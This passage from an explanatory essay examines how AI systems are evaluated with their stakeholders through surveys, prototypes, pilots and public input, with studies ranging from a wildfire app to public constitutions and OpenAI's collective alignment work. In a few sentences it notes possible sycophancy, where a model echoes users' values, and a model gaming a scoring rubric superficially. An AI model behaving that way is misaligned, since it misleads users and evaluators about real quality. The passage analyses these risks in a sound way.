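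The researchers held a 90-minute online town hall in December 2025, before anyone had trained a model to produce the scores. Seven residents listened to presentations, discussed the idea and completed a 31-question survey in three parts. They saw drawings of eight screens, including one with an invented score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10, labelled "high risk". Other screens explained the score and its uncertainty and suggested actions such as trimming shrubs. Another 23 people watched a recording and answered the same survey by mid-March 2026. The researchers offered respondents a $20 gift card.

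Twenty of the 30 respondents (66.7%) said they were likely or very likely to use the app. The respondents had answered flyers, social media posts and messages through community networks, and Hosseini and colleagues make no claim about the county as a whole. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 81%.

Other answers in the survey suggest that fewer people would use the app than said they would. Of the 29 people who answered a question about existing wildfire apps, websites and alerts, 17 used none. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the score's usefulness at 3.87 on average, but their willingness to act on the app's insights averaged 3.50 and their comfort with its visual assessment 3.30. People who expected to use the app also tended to expect to save or share their results, with a rank correlation of 0.752 (1 would mean that both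 answers put people in the same order). This correlation is strong, but it is between two intentions and doesn't show whether people would act on either.

The answers about fairness are even harder to interpret because there was no model to judge. Most respondents (76.7%) still rated the app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods. The town hall discussion was more useful. Participants named risks that the app might overlook, including wind, eucalyptus trees, vacant lots and badly kept neighbouring properties, most of which would not appear in a photograph of one house.

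Early surveys are better for finding practical obstacles than for predicting demand, because people describe their present circumstances more reliably than they predict their future behavior. Of the 29 respondents who answered a question about what might stop them from following the app's advice, 19 chose cost, 12 chose time and 11 chose restrictions imposed by a homeowners' association or on the property. Only one doubted that the advice would reduce the risk. A tenant probably knows whether her landlord would let her replace the fence, even if she is wrong about which apps she will use next year.

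### From answers to requirements

Hosseini and colleagues turned the answers into what they call the AI Value Map. They looked for related patterns in the survey and the discussion, grouped them into nine values or concerns, and summarised the evidence for each. They then wrote requirements and noted what might happen if the developers ignored them. These are four of the nine, in shortened form:

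| Concern | What residents reported | Requirement | If developers ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Cost and property restrictions stood in the way | Show the cost, effort and permission each action needs, and adapt the advice to owners and renters | Residents may overlook actions open to them |
| Explanation | They asked what "72/100" meant | Show a colour, a number and a label together, and highlight the relevant features in the photograph | Residents may misread or dismiss the score |
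| Fairness | Nearby land and vegetation matter too | Explain which shared conditions count, and test the app in different neighbourhoods before calling it fair | Systematic differences may go unnoticed |
| Privacy | 18 of 28 worried about privacy or data security | Explain data use before upload, allow deletion, and share data only with separate consent | Residents may not upload photographs |

An outsider can use the map to check whether a complaint led to a requirement, and later whether the developers met it. The last column gives predictions that the developers could test with a prototype. For example, they could show only one of two groups a clear data policy before the upload screen and compare how many people in each group continue.

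But many of the predicted consequences concern whether people will trust the app and keep using it. An app could satisfy its users' privacy concerns and still expose them to harm they don't notice. The researchers also wrote the requirements themselves and have not yet refined them with residents, so the map shows how residents' concerns influenced the design, but not whether residents agree with the result.

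They might disagree about insurance, for example. One resident hoped the app would help keep the house insurable, while another feared that the developers would sell the data to insurance companies. In the map's solution, the app is separate from insurers by default, and residents can export their own records. This seems fair to both, but an insurer could demand the exported records before renewing a policy. The residents would then need a rule about insurers as well as a setting in the app.

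### The people recruitment did not reach

The recruitment materials encouraged residents of Altadena, Pasadena and Pacific Palisades to take part because the fires had affected them. Three respondents lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. Across the sample, 83.3% had never experienced a wildfire evacuation or property damage, and average concern about wildfire in their neighbourhood was only 2.43 out of 5.

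This affects the requirements as well as the percentages. Because respondents reported little concern, the map includes a recommendation to present the app as a way to prepare and to avoid causing alarm. That may suit someone who has never had to evacuate, but a family that lost its house might find the same tone evasive. People from Altadena could also have compared the app's list of risk factors with what they saw happen on their streets. The fire damaged historically Black neighbourhoods there, so the absence of people from Altadena matters particularly for the fairness requirement.

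Hosseini and colleagues don't explain why nobody from Altadena or Pacific Palisades responded, but people who are rebuilding or living elsewhere may have little time for a survey about an app that doesn't exist. The researchers plan to work more directly in these communities. An evaluator who wants to hear from them will probably have to work through local organisations, pay people properly for their time and accept a slower project. Until the evaluator has heard from them, they should leave open any requirements that depend on these communities' experience.

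### Letting people try something that works

A mock-up that people can handle usually gives better evidence than a drawing, as UTOPIA's typographers found. Friedman and colleagues describe a project on how to give doctors emergency access to heart implants while preventing anyone else from reprogramming them. Researchers showed patients rough models of possible solutions, including a bracelet printed with the device's password, a tattoo of the password visible only under ultraviolet light, and an electronic wristband. Patients can say a good deal about whether they would wear such a bracelet every day before engineers have built a working system.

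People learn much less from an AI system's appearance than from how it responds. Before building the system, researchers can have a person secretly produce its responses, a technique called Wizard of Oz. One researcher used this technique to study what children thought of a computer character as they played noughts and crosses with it. The method shows how people react to a certain kind of behaviour, but the hidden person may be more sensible than the eventual program and is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

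A technology probe is a simple working system that researchers give people to learn how they use it and what they want from later designs. Yoo and colleagues built one called Zenny, a chatbot that 17 people with experience of depression tried. People normally use a probe in their daily lives, but the researchers considered that too risky here, so they let participants use Zenny only during interviews of about an hour. They also tested its answers in advance and provided a list of crisis services. Participants worked through two to four situations, such as finding a new therapist or getting out of the house more often, and could also ask their own questions.

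Using Zenny led participants to problems that a general question about "helpful advice" would probably not have revealed. Zenny advised one participant, whose fibromyalgia makes exercise difficult, to stay active. It suggested that another look for a therapist through her insurer's website, but she knew from experience that the site listed in-network therapists regardless of quality. It told a third that her medication is commonly prescribed for bipolar disorder, which her doctor hadn't mentioned. That may have been correct, but Yoo and colleagues point out that extra information like this doesn't always help the relationship between patient and clinician.

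One participant disliked Zenny's suggestions of yoga and stretching and told the chatbot to ask about his hobbies first. It did, and its advice improved. Others also wanted a chatbot to understand them before it offered a list of tips. But many participants worried about giving a company such private information. Some already searched for mental health topics in a private browser window, or phrased their questions to chatbots as general ones. People who protect themselves this way withhold the details needed to tailor the advice. If the researchers had asked about personalisation and privacy separately, they could have recorded support for both without noticing the conflict.

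Participants in the probe called the chatbot surprising and even shockingly helpful, but the researchers were hesitant to endorse the technology. They wrote that work on anticipating its harms was still at an early stage, and they feared that insurers or employers could use such chatbots against people with depression. An hour's session also can't show whether someone will come to rely on a chatbot and see less of other people. To protect participants, the researchers rightly left out situations involving suicide or self-harm, though participants raised the issue anyway. The session therefore tested Zenny's everyday advice, and other methods would have to test the situations where a bad answer would do the most damage.

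### From the laboratory to the clinic

Testing a finished model in a laboratory doesn't resolve Collingridge's problem either, because the conditions of use can change how well the model works. An early and influential example is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system had done well on existing photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that social and environmental conditions affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

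Lighting was one of these conditions. Nurses photograph the back of the eye, which works best in a dark room, and many clinics didn't have one. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs taken in the first months because it couldn't grade them reliably. This was safer than guessing, but a patient whose photograph was rejected might have to travel to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting for results.

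The rejected photographs would hardly affect an accuracy score calculated only on photographs that the system accepts, but a patient who loses a day's pay to travel for a second examination would consider the rejection a serious failure. An evaluator could have noticed this problem before installation only by visiting a clinic, taking photographs in its usual light and following a patient through the whole appointment.

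In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede recommends evaluating systems in clinics and working with clinicians and patients before wide deployment. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, adds that studying how care is delivered can show how an algorithm might hinder diagnosis. These 2020 findings don't describe current eye-screening systems, but they show that a laboratory test can measure a model correctly and still give a misleading picture of the service that uses it.

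### When the values change

A trial in real clinics still measures a system against the values people hold at the time, and using a technology can change those values. Van de Poel noted that VSD had paid little attention to such changes, and distinguished several kinds. A new value can emerge, an existing one can become relevant to a technology, or people can change their minds about how important a value is, what it means or what it requires of the design. In the PhoneTracker story, parents at first think that trust means leaving a teenager alone. If enough of them install the app, they may come to think that responsible care includes checking a child's messages.

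One way to prepare is to work out how values might shift. Wildt and Schweizer used a method called cross-impact balances to do this for voice assistants and for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The analyst lists the relevant factors and the forms each could take, then rates how strongly each form encourages or discourages the others. A combination is a consistent scenario if its forms support one another. Wildt and Schweizer found the method useful for building scenarios of value change and for understanding the mechanisms behind it. The ratings are people's judgements, so a consistent scenario isn't a forecast.

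Designers can also leave room for values they fail to foresee. Van de Poel recommends making systems adaptable, flexible or robust. Developers can alter an adaptable system. People can put a flexible one to a different use without altering it, as when the housing association's staff switch off the ranking and sort requests by hand. A robust system keeps working acceptably as values change. Friedman and colleagues cite UrbanSim, which its programmers designed to make new indicators easier to add. They also advise that any system that releases personal information should have a way to stop the release and let people confirm that it has stopped.

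This is harder for evaluators than for designers, because evaluators have to decide which values to judge by. Suppose that most parents object to PhoneTracker before its release and most approve three years later. They may have learned that it does less harm than they feared, or they may have got used to something harmful. A survey taken only after three years would show only the approval. An evaluator should at least record the earlier objections and ask people why their views changed. Answers from the teenagers, who never had a choice, would be particularly useful.

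### Pilots and monitoring

Some effects of a system appear only in use, so some people have to be exposed to it before those effects are known. Staged pilots limit the number of people exposed and keep the old system available as a fallback. In a first stage, the housing association could let the repair tool rank requests while staff kept sorting them by hand without seeing its rankings. Comparing the tool's rankings with the staff's would reveal many errors at no risk to tenants. But this couldn't show whether staff would stop reading messages carefully once they relied on the tool, so the association would then need to have staff use its rankings in a few buildings.

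Small pilots are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose that tenants in those buildings report 60 dangerous faults and the tool misses none. If its true rate of missing them is p, and each report is independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

The chance of a perfect result falls to 5% when the true miss rate, p, is about 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 5%, or nearly 50 missed faults in every 1,000. To rule out a rate above 1%, the association would need about 300 dangerous faults without a miss.

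The uncertainty is greater for small groups. If an eighth of the reports come from tenants who don't write fluent English, the pilot will include only seven or eight of theirs. Even if the tool catches all eight, its true failure rate for these tenants could be as high as 31%. The association could reduce the uncertainty by choosing buildings where more of them live, but that would put more of the risk on the people the tool is most likely to fail.

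The association should therefore decide before the pilot what would justify stopping it, such as one missed gas leak, and who has the power to do so. It should also keep monitoring the tool afterwards, because a problem that the pilot seemed to rule out could arise with a later version or a new group of tenants. Monitoring requires paid staff to investigate complaints, and an organisation may be tempted to cut those staff and their funding after a successful launch.

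Even a well-run test puts someone at risk. In a 2016 article on experimental technology, Van de Poel proposed treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, with conditions like those for medical research. The organisers should run the experiment only if they have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. They should contain the hazards, increase the scale gradually and be willing to stop. They should also inform the people exposed, give them influence over the experiment, protect vulnerable people, and share the risks and benefits fairly.

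These conditions are hard to meet in a block of flats, because a tenant who declines to take part still lives beside neighbours whose reports of gas leaks go through the tool. The association could let each tenant ask for a person to read their requests, and could give the tenants' committee the power to end the pilot. Both would cost money and make the results harder to interpret, since the tenants who opt out may be the ones with most reason to worry. But the alternative, introducing the tool in every building at once, would expose all the tenants to the same uncertainty and make the tool harder to withdraw.

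### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting people is slow and pilots are risky, so some researchers and companies have proposed asking language models to answer as if they were participants. An evaluator could tell a model to answer as a 60-year-old tenant in Altadena and collect a thousand answers the same day. William Agnew and colleagues reviewed such proposals, which aimed to save money and increase the diversity of data, in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024). They argue that the proposals conflict with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding that underlie research with human participants.

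Two of these objections would apply even to a perfect imitation. If a model correctly predicted every answer the Altadena tenant would give, she would still have had no say in the app, and might not know that anyone had consulted a copy of her. She could not refuse to take part or complain that the developers had ignored her. PD treats participation as a right, so under PD even perfect predictions could not replace it. An evaluator who only wants to know what people would say could accept the lack of participation if the predictions were good.

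In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched the participants' own about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the 85% accuracy that Park and colleagues report. The model was much more accurate with the interviews than with only a person's age and location, but the researchers had to interview over a thousand people first.

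A later test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues simulated members of an American survey panel using the members' extensive earlier answers. They then ran 19 new studies with both the people and their simulations and compared the answers on 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. The simulations worked better for people who were more educated, wealthier and politically moderate.

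The two studies used different questions and methods, and also different measures, which matters to an evaluator. Suppose 90 of 100 tenants approve of the repair tool. A model that predicts "approve" for everyone will be right 90% of the time, but it can't identify any of the ten who object or what they object to. A correlation shows whether the simulation can tell people apart, which it must do before an evaluator can use it to find the tenants a tool would harm.

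The weaker results for less educated and poorer people are a particular problem because these are often the people recruitment fails to reach. If simulated residents of Altadena were used to fill the gap in the wildfire study, nobody could check the simulation's accuracy there without real answers from Altadena. Good results from elsewhere in the county wouldn't show that the simulation was accurate in Altadena.

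Before meeting anyone, an evaluator can still use a language model to find confusing survey questions or generate objections to a design, and can discard any bad suggestions. Hosseini and colleagues might have found the point about eucalyptus trees this way and raised it with residents at the town hall. They would still have had to ask residents to find out how many of them couldn't afford to act on the app's advice.

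## General-purpose models that have no fixed use

Everyone at the town hall knew what the wildfire app was for, even though it existed only as drawings. A large language model has no fixed use. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text, and other people then use it to tutor children, summarise medical notes, look for fraud or write wedding speeches.

Models with no fixed use are a problem for both traditions. An evaluator could list in an afternoon everyone the housing association's repair tool might affect, but the list for a general-purpose model is endless, because it includes anyone who might type a question, anyone they might ask about, and everyone whose writing went into the training data. Values are also harder to define without a specific setting. The designers of a health app can ask patients whether privacy means secrecy or control, but nobody can settle that question for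 health apps, divorce cases and homework all at once. UTOPIA's typographers could report a fault to the designers working beside them, but when an evaluator finds a fault in a general-purpose model, it may be unclear whether the model's developer, the company that adapted the model or the hospital that bought the result should fix it.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school teacher who has to say whether it matters more for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. Her answer will draw on very little of what she knows. But if someone asks her about a tutoring program in her own classroom, she can say which pupils would copy its answers and which would give up.

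### Layers between the model and its users

Suresh and colleagues reviewed attempts to involve outsiders in shaping these models, which they call foundation models. They rated each attempt on a four-step scale from *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*: consulting people, including them in particular choices, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process. Most attempts reached only the first or second step. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits what people can achieve by intervening directly in a foundation model.

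They give two causes for the ceiling on participation. The companies that build the models answer to shareholders and have little reason to share control, especially if they aren't liable for what happens when others use the models. The models are also meant to work everywhere, while participation works best when it draws on people's knowledge of one place. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) wouldn't remove the ceiling, because a central organisation would still have to build the model and few others could afford to run it.

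One proposal is to let people participate in layers built above the base model. The layers' names come from carpentry, where a subfloor is the level surface that a builder lays over the foundation before the visible floor.

| Layer | What it contains | What participants could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The base model, before anyone adapts it | General rules of behaviour, and demands about training data |
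| Subfloor | Shared data, adapted models, audits and rules for one field, such as healthcare | Which harms to test for, what data to collect, how people report problems |
| Surface | One application in one place | Whether to use a model at all, what it must do there, how people can opt out or complain |

One of the paper's cases is a program that listens to a medical appointment, transcribes it and drafts the doctor's note. It has to understand many accents and dialects, and patients need a way to refuse it. A single clinic probably has too few recordings of the less common dialects to test it properly. At the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities. An organisation in a mostly Black community might collect examples of African American Language and ask Black midwives which errors would be dangerous in maternity care. Another might collect recordings of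 Asian-American immigrants' accents and ask which errors would be dangerous in mental health care. Together they could adapt a shared speech model and audit it for both sets of risks. Each hospital would then decide with its own patients whether to use the program in the examination room.

The subfloor gives the evaluator a limited set of people to consult and a specific setting in which to judge accuracy. It can also give participants bargaining power with the developer. In a second case, a union of media workers assembles a collection of licensed articles and demands that developers either pay to use it or remove its members' work from their data. Local unions used UTOPIA's requirements in a similar way.

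All the cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with someone who knows the field. They also see several ways the scheme could go wrong. A subfloor for something as broad as the English language would recreate the central control it was supposed to break up. If the transcription program left out a symptom, the developer, the patient organisations and the hospital could blame one another. The organisations would also take a lot of work to run, often by people from communities that already have little time to spare.

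### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Several developers have nevertheless tried to gather public values for a model as a whole. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. The researchers came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Their models are long out of date, but few later projects have compared two models so carefully.

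"Collective Constitutional AI: Aligning a Language Model with Public Input" adapted Constitutional AI, a method in which developers use a written list of principles (the constitution) to train a model to prefer some responses over others. To write a public constitution, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match for race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. This excluded people who had never heard of chatbots but might still be affected by them, such as job applicants whose letters an employer summarises with one.

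Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements about how an AI should behave. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

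To choose among these, they sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern and gave each statement a score:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with statement s. Because these probabilities are multiplied, strong support in one group can't easily make up for opposition in the other. For example, suppose group A has two-thirds of the participants. If 90% of A and 50% of B agree with a statement, its overall support is about 77%, but its score is 0.45. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

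*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the experiment as pointing towards more democratic AI, but notes that it still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form one of the groups. If 10% of each group object to a principle and everyone else agrees, the principle scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. Under VSD's rule of thumb for value dams, strong opposition from 10% of stakeholders would usually keep a feature out.

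The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

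The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard benchmark, including disability. In 500 comparisons, human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The models differed by 22 points on a second scale, which was barely significant and would mean one model winning about 53% of the time. The paper calls this scale harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it's hard to say which model did better on it.

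The public model's answers to opinion polls were also slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined more often to give an opinion, which would fit the public's wish for impartiality. If so, the result is not a failure, since people may hold strong views on immigration and still not want a chatbot to have any.

Huang and colleagues say that none of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. They do report suggestive examples, such as one in which the public model explained why scientists accept that the moon landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

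The experiment is incomplete as PD. Participants proposed rules in their own words, and the rules changed a real model, which is more than most consultations achieve. But the raters came from a separate pool, and the experiment did not let voters try the model and then revise their statements, whereas UTOPIA's typographers could revise their requests after trying a mock-up. Participants also had no say over the training data, the model's uses or its release. Suresh and colleagues classify the project's aims and choice of participants as inclusion, but they classify what participants could affect, and how, only as consultation.

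From a VSD perspective, the handling of value tensions is the weakest part. The researchers chose each principle independently and left the model to trade them off. Suresh and colleagues add that keeping only widely shared principles removed the controversial ones, such as those about whether to put individual or collective good first. Yet a hospital or school would need guidance on these conflicts.

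### Asking about answers instead of rules

OpenAI instead began with a grant programme, choosing 10 teams from almost 1,000 applications, and then ran pilot studies. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), around 1,000 people in these studies reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each request, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer. They didn't read the Model Spec. The study follows VSD's advice to ask about concrete cases, although OpenAI wrote the cases.

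To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, that figure should be compared with 50%, the rate at which two random rankings would agree. The ranker had also already learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

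OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and checked whether the ranker then agreed with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher found things the automated method missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read a million people's explanations.

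OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, reports that participants supported allowing political content tailored to particular audiences and a change on erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI rejected the first and postponed the second. OpenAI explains that participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political manipulation.

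A VSD evaluator might well side with OpenAI on the political content. The person who asks for a tailored message is a direct stakeholder, and the voters who receive thousands of such messages are indirect ones. A study that shows people one conversation at a time tends to miss the voters. Under PD, though, it matters that OpenAI overruled the participants without showing them the manipulation problem and asking again. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants, so even the adopted changes may not reflect what the participants meant.

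The tests also measured only whether rewording the document brought the ranker closer to the participants, not whether a model trained on the new wording would treat anyone better.

### Criteria written by the public

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), from the same effort, presents a tool for judging models, built from the criteria that participants rated and wrote for each request in the 2025 study. After cleaning, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 requests. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal penalties and to avoid repeating the stereotype. Some wanted it to state a moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold him.

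These lists resemble the lower levels of a value hierarchy, except that each request takes the place of a fixed setting of use. They can also cover indirect stakeholders. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion was that the chatbot should encourage the parent to express unconditional love whatever the child's orientation. The child was not part of the conversation, but some participants had evidently considered them.

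Hitzig and colleagues combined the criteria into a score. Each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so each of those has only one rating. If that rating is 10, the criterion adds 10 to the score, as much as one that 16 people rate at 5 on average (5 × 2). A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. It is easier to use but, as Hitzig and colleagues say, tends to favour the dominant views in the group.

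To test the scores, 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before, ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the averaged ranking of the whole crowd on about 75% of pairs. They therefore predict the group's average preference much better than a given person's preference. An evaluator who cares about people with unusual needs should be wary of them.

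The researchers then scored five models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. All scored above 50%, and the lowest-scoring was an internal version that complied more often with harmful requests. They present the tool as a way to diagnose models and don't report using the results to change a model or the Model Spec. They also warn against training a model to maximise the score, since it might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

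### Lego, Play-Doh and AI agents

Rankings and votes start from something the developer has prepared, but a group at the University of Southampton gave people art supplies instead. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's three workshops on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Eight members of the public came to the first and six to the second, including students, priests, journalists and retirees.

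The participants completed stories that began with someone waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm the community it was for. They produced 14 agents, each with a use and a story. The participants had invented the missing settings themselves, which suggests that people find it more natural to think about an agent for particular people than about agents in general.

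The 43 participants in the third workshop were officials, AI and industry experts, and people from non-governmental organisations. In five groups, they placed the agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and discussed whether the agents would work and what they would need from government and industry. The people who had made the agents weren't there, so they couldn't explain what an agent was really for, or change it, if an expert said it was impractical. Schneiders and colleagues regret this and suggest keeping the same people involved from start to finish.

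The researchers also found that laypeople and experts didn't share a vocabulary. They had to explain what an agent was before anyone could design one, and they accept that their explanation probably influenced the results. The format is closer to PD's mock-up sessions than any of the surveys are, but no developer had agreed to build anything. With 14 members of the public, the study can show what some people would want an agent to do, but it provides very little evidence of how many others would agree.

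### Values in real conversations

If nobody can predict how people will use a model, an evaluator might study how they use it after release. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined 700,000 conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over eight days in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on fact. To protect privacy, Claude read the conversations and labelled the values in them, and the researchers saw only aggregated results.

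They counted a value whenever a consideration of what is good or important seemed to guide Claude's response. For example, if someone complained about their role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, that could count as "personal agency". They found 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for its users. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9% and "transparency" in 17.4%. Other values came up disproportionately in particular contexts, such as "healthy boundaries" when people asked for relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events.

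Claude supported the person's values, strongly or mildly, in 42.7% of the conversations, or about two-thirds of those with values to respond to. It resisted them in 5.4%, often when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. These shares depend on the labelling instructions. One part of the analysis found human values in 45% of conversations and another found them in 64%, perhaps because the first counted only values that people stated outright.

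This is much better evidence of how a model behaves than a questionnaire about its values, and it covers settings that nobody in a workshop would have thought of. But it doesn't show that the model served anyone's values. Suppose a student asks whether to leave university for a job, and Claude's answer emphasises personal growth. The label would be "personal growth" whether the student flourished or ended up in debt, and even if the student had wanted to hear about money. Likewise, the 23.4% for helpfulness measures how often Claude seemed to be trying to help, not how often it succeeded.

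Even agreement between Claude and the user can be misleading. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed the same value back in 20.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues say further research is needed to determine whether this is appropriate or sycophantic. A user who values "honesty" may get an answer that repeats the word but doesn't tell them their business plan is bad. Their partner or employees, who may have more to lose from the plan, appear in the data only as the user describes them.

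The researchers list other limits. Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own responses. The privacy rules remove anything that occurs in only one or a few conversations, which could include a rare but serious harm. The method also needs a released model with many users, so it can't help decide whether to release one. Because the conversations came from Anthropic's own chat service, they reveal little about the products other companies build on its models.

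For VSD and PD, the most useful result may be the list of settings found in the conversations, because it gives evaluators a starting point that they otherwise lack with a general-purpose model. An evaluator who learns that many people ask a model for relationship advice can recruit some of them, along with counsellors and people whose partners have followed such advice. The evaluator can then ask them what "healthy boundaries" should mean and whether the advice helped.

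### The application or the base model

The evidence so far gives some support to the view that participation should happen at the level of the application. The public constitution's emphasis on impartiality is an example. Most people would probably want a general chatbot to stay out of politics, but a school that wants a debating partner for its pupils needs one that will argue a side. The 1,002 participants weren't asked about debating practice, and nobody could have asked them about every such use. Teachers and pupils at the school can say what they need, try the chatbot and refuse it. Suresh and colleagues make refusal an important part of the surface layer, and developer-run projects leave out this part of PD.

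The case for extending participation to the base model is that later builders inherit its choices. Suresh and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model keeps the base model's limitations, including its biases, and that the same error can recur in every product built on it. A clinic that builds on the model can't remove an author's novel from the training data or add a dialect that the developer neglected. Benefits can spread the same way, since anyone who built on the model trained on the public constitution would have started with one that scored better on bias.

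Suresh and colleagues see the two as complementary. They think participation at the foundation is worthwhile but "not, by itself, enough". One way to decide what needs participation at the foundation is to ask what a later builder could undo. A school can usually change a chatbot's tone with a line of instructions, so the developer's default tone matters less. But it can do little about missing languages or work the developer used without permission, so the people affected need a say before or during training.

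If the housing association's repair tool ran on another company's language model, both the tool and the model would need testing. Suppose the model often misunderstood messages from tenants who write little English. The association would discover this when it tested whether the tool treats tenants evenly, and could have staff telephone those tenants. But it couldn't fix the model, and every other landlord using it would have the same problem. Landlords and tenants' organisations could pool the messages that the model misunderstood, with the tenants' permission, and use them to test any model a landlord considers buying. The developer would then hear about the fault from a large group of customers instead of one, and the tenants would have helped to decide what counts as understanding them.

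## Whether stakeholders' findings change the decision

A landlord who finds that a language model misunderstands tenants can threaten to buy a different one, an option the tenants usually don't have. If they report that the housing association's repair tool treats them unevenly, the association can fix the tool, withdraw it, or acknowledge the report and change nothing. In the last case even a careful evaluation does the tenants little good, so an evaluator needs to know how often participation gives people any influence over the decision.

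### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) presents the best-known scale for this, with eight rungs ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation, and she took her examples from the federal urban renewal, anti-poverty and Model Cities programmes.

| Group | Rungs, from the bottom up | What citizens get |
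|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Officials "educate" or "cure" them |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | They hear and can speak, and at placation they begin to have some influence |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | They negotiate with officials, hold most of the votes, or run the programme |

Arnstein accepts that consultation can be a legitimate step towards full participation, but she calls consultation alone a sham because nothing assures people that officials will take their views into account. She lists attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings as the usual methods. Much of VSD's empirical work would therefore count as consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder, unless somebody has to act on its findings. OpenAI's survey of people in 19 countries also belongs on that rung, since the company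 decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

The method alone doesn't determine the rung. A survey of tenants is consultation if the housing association then does as it likes. The same survey would give tenants real power over the outcome if the association had promised in writing to withdraw the tool if more than a tenth of any group reported a dangerous delay.

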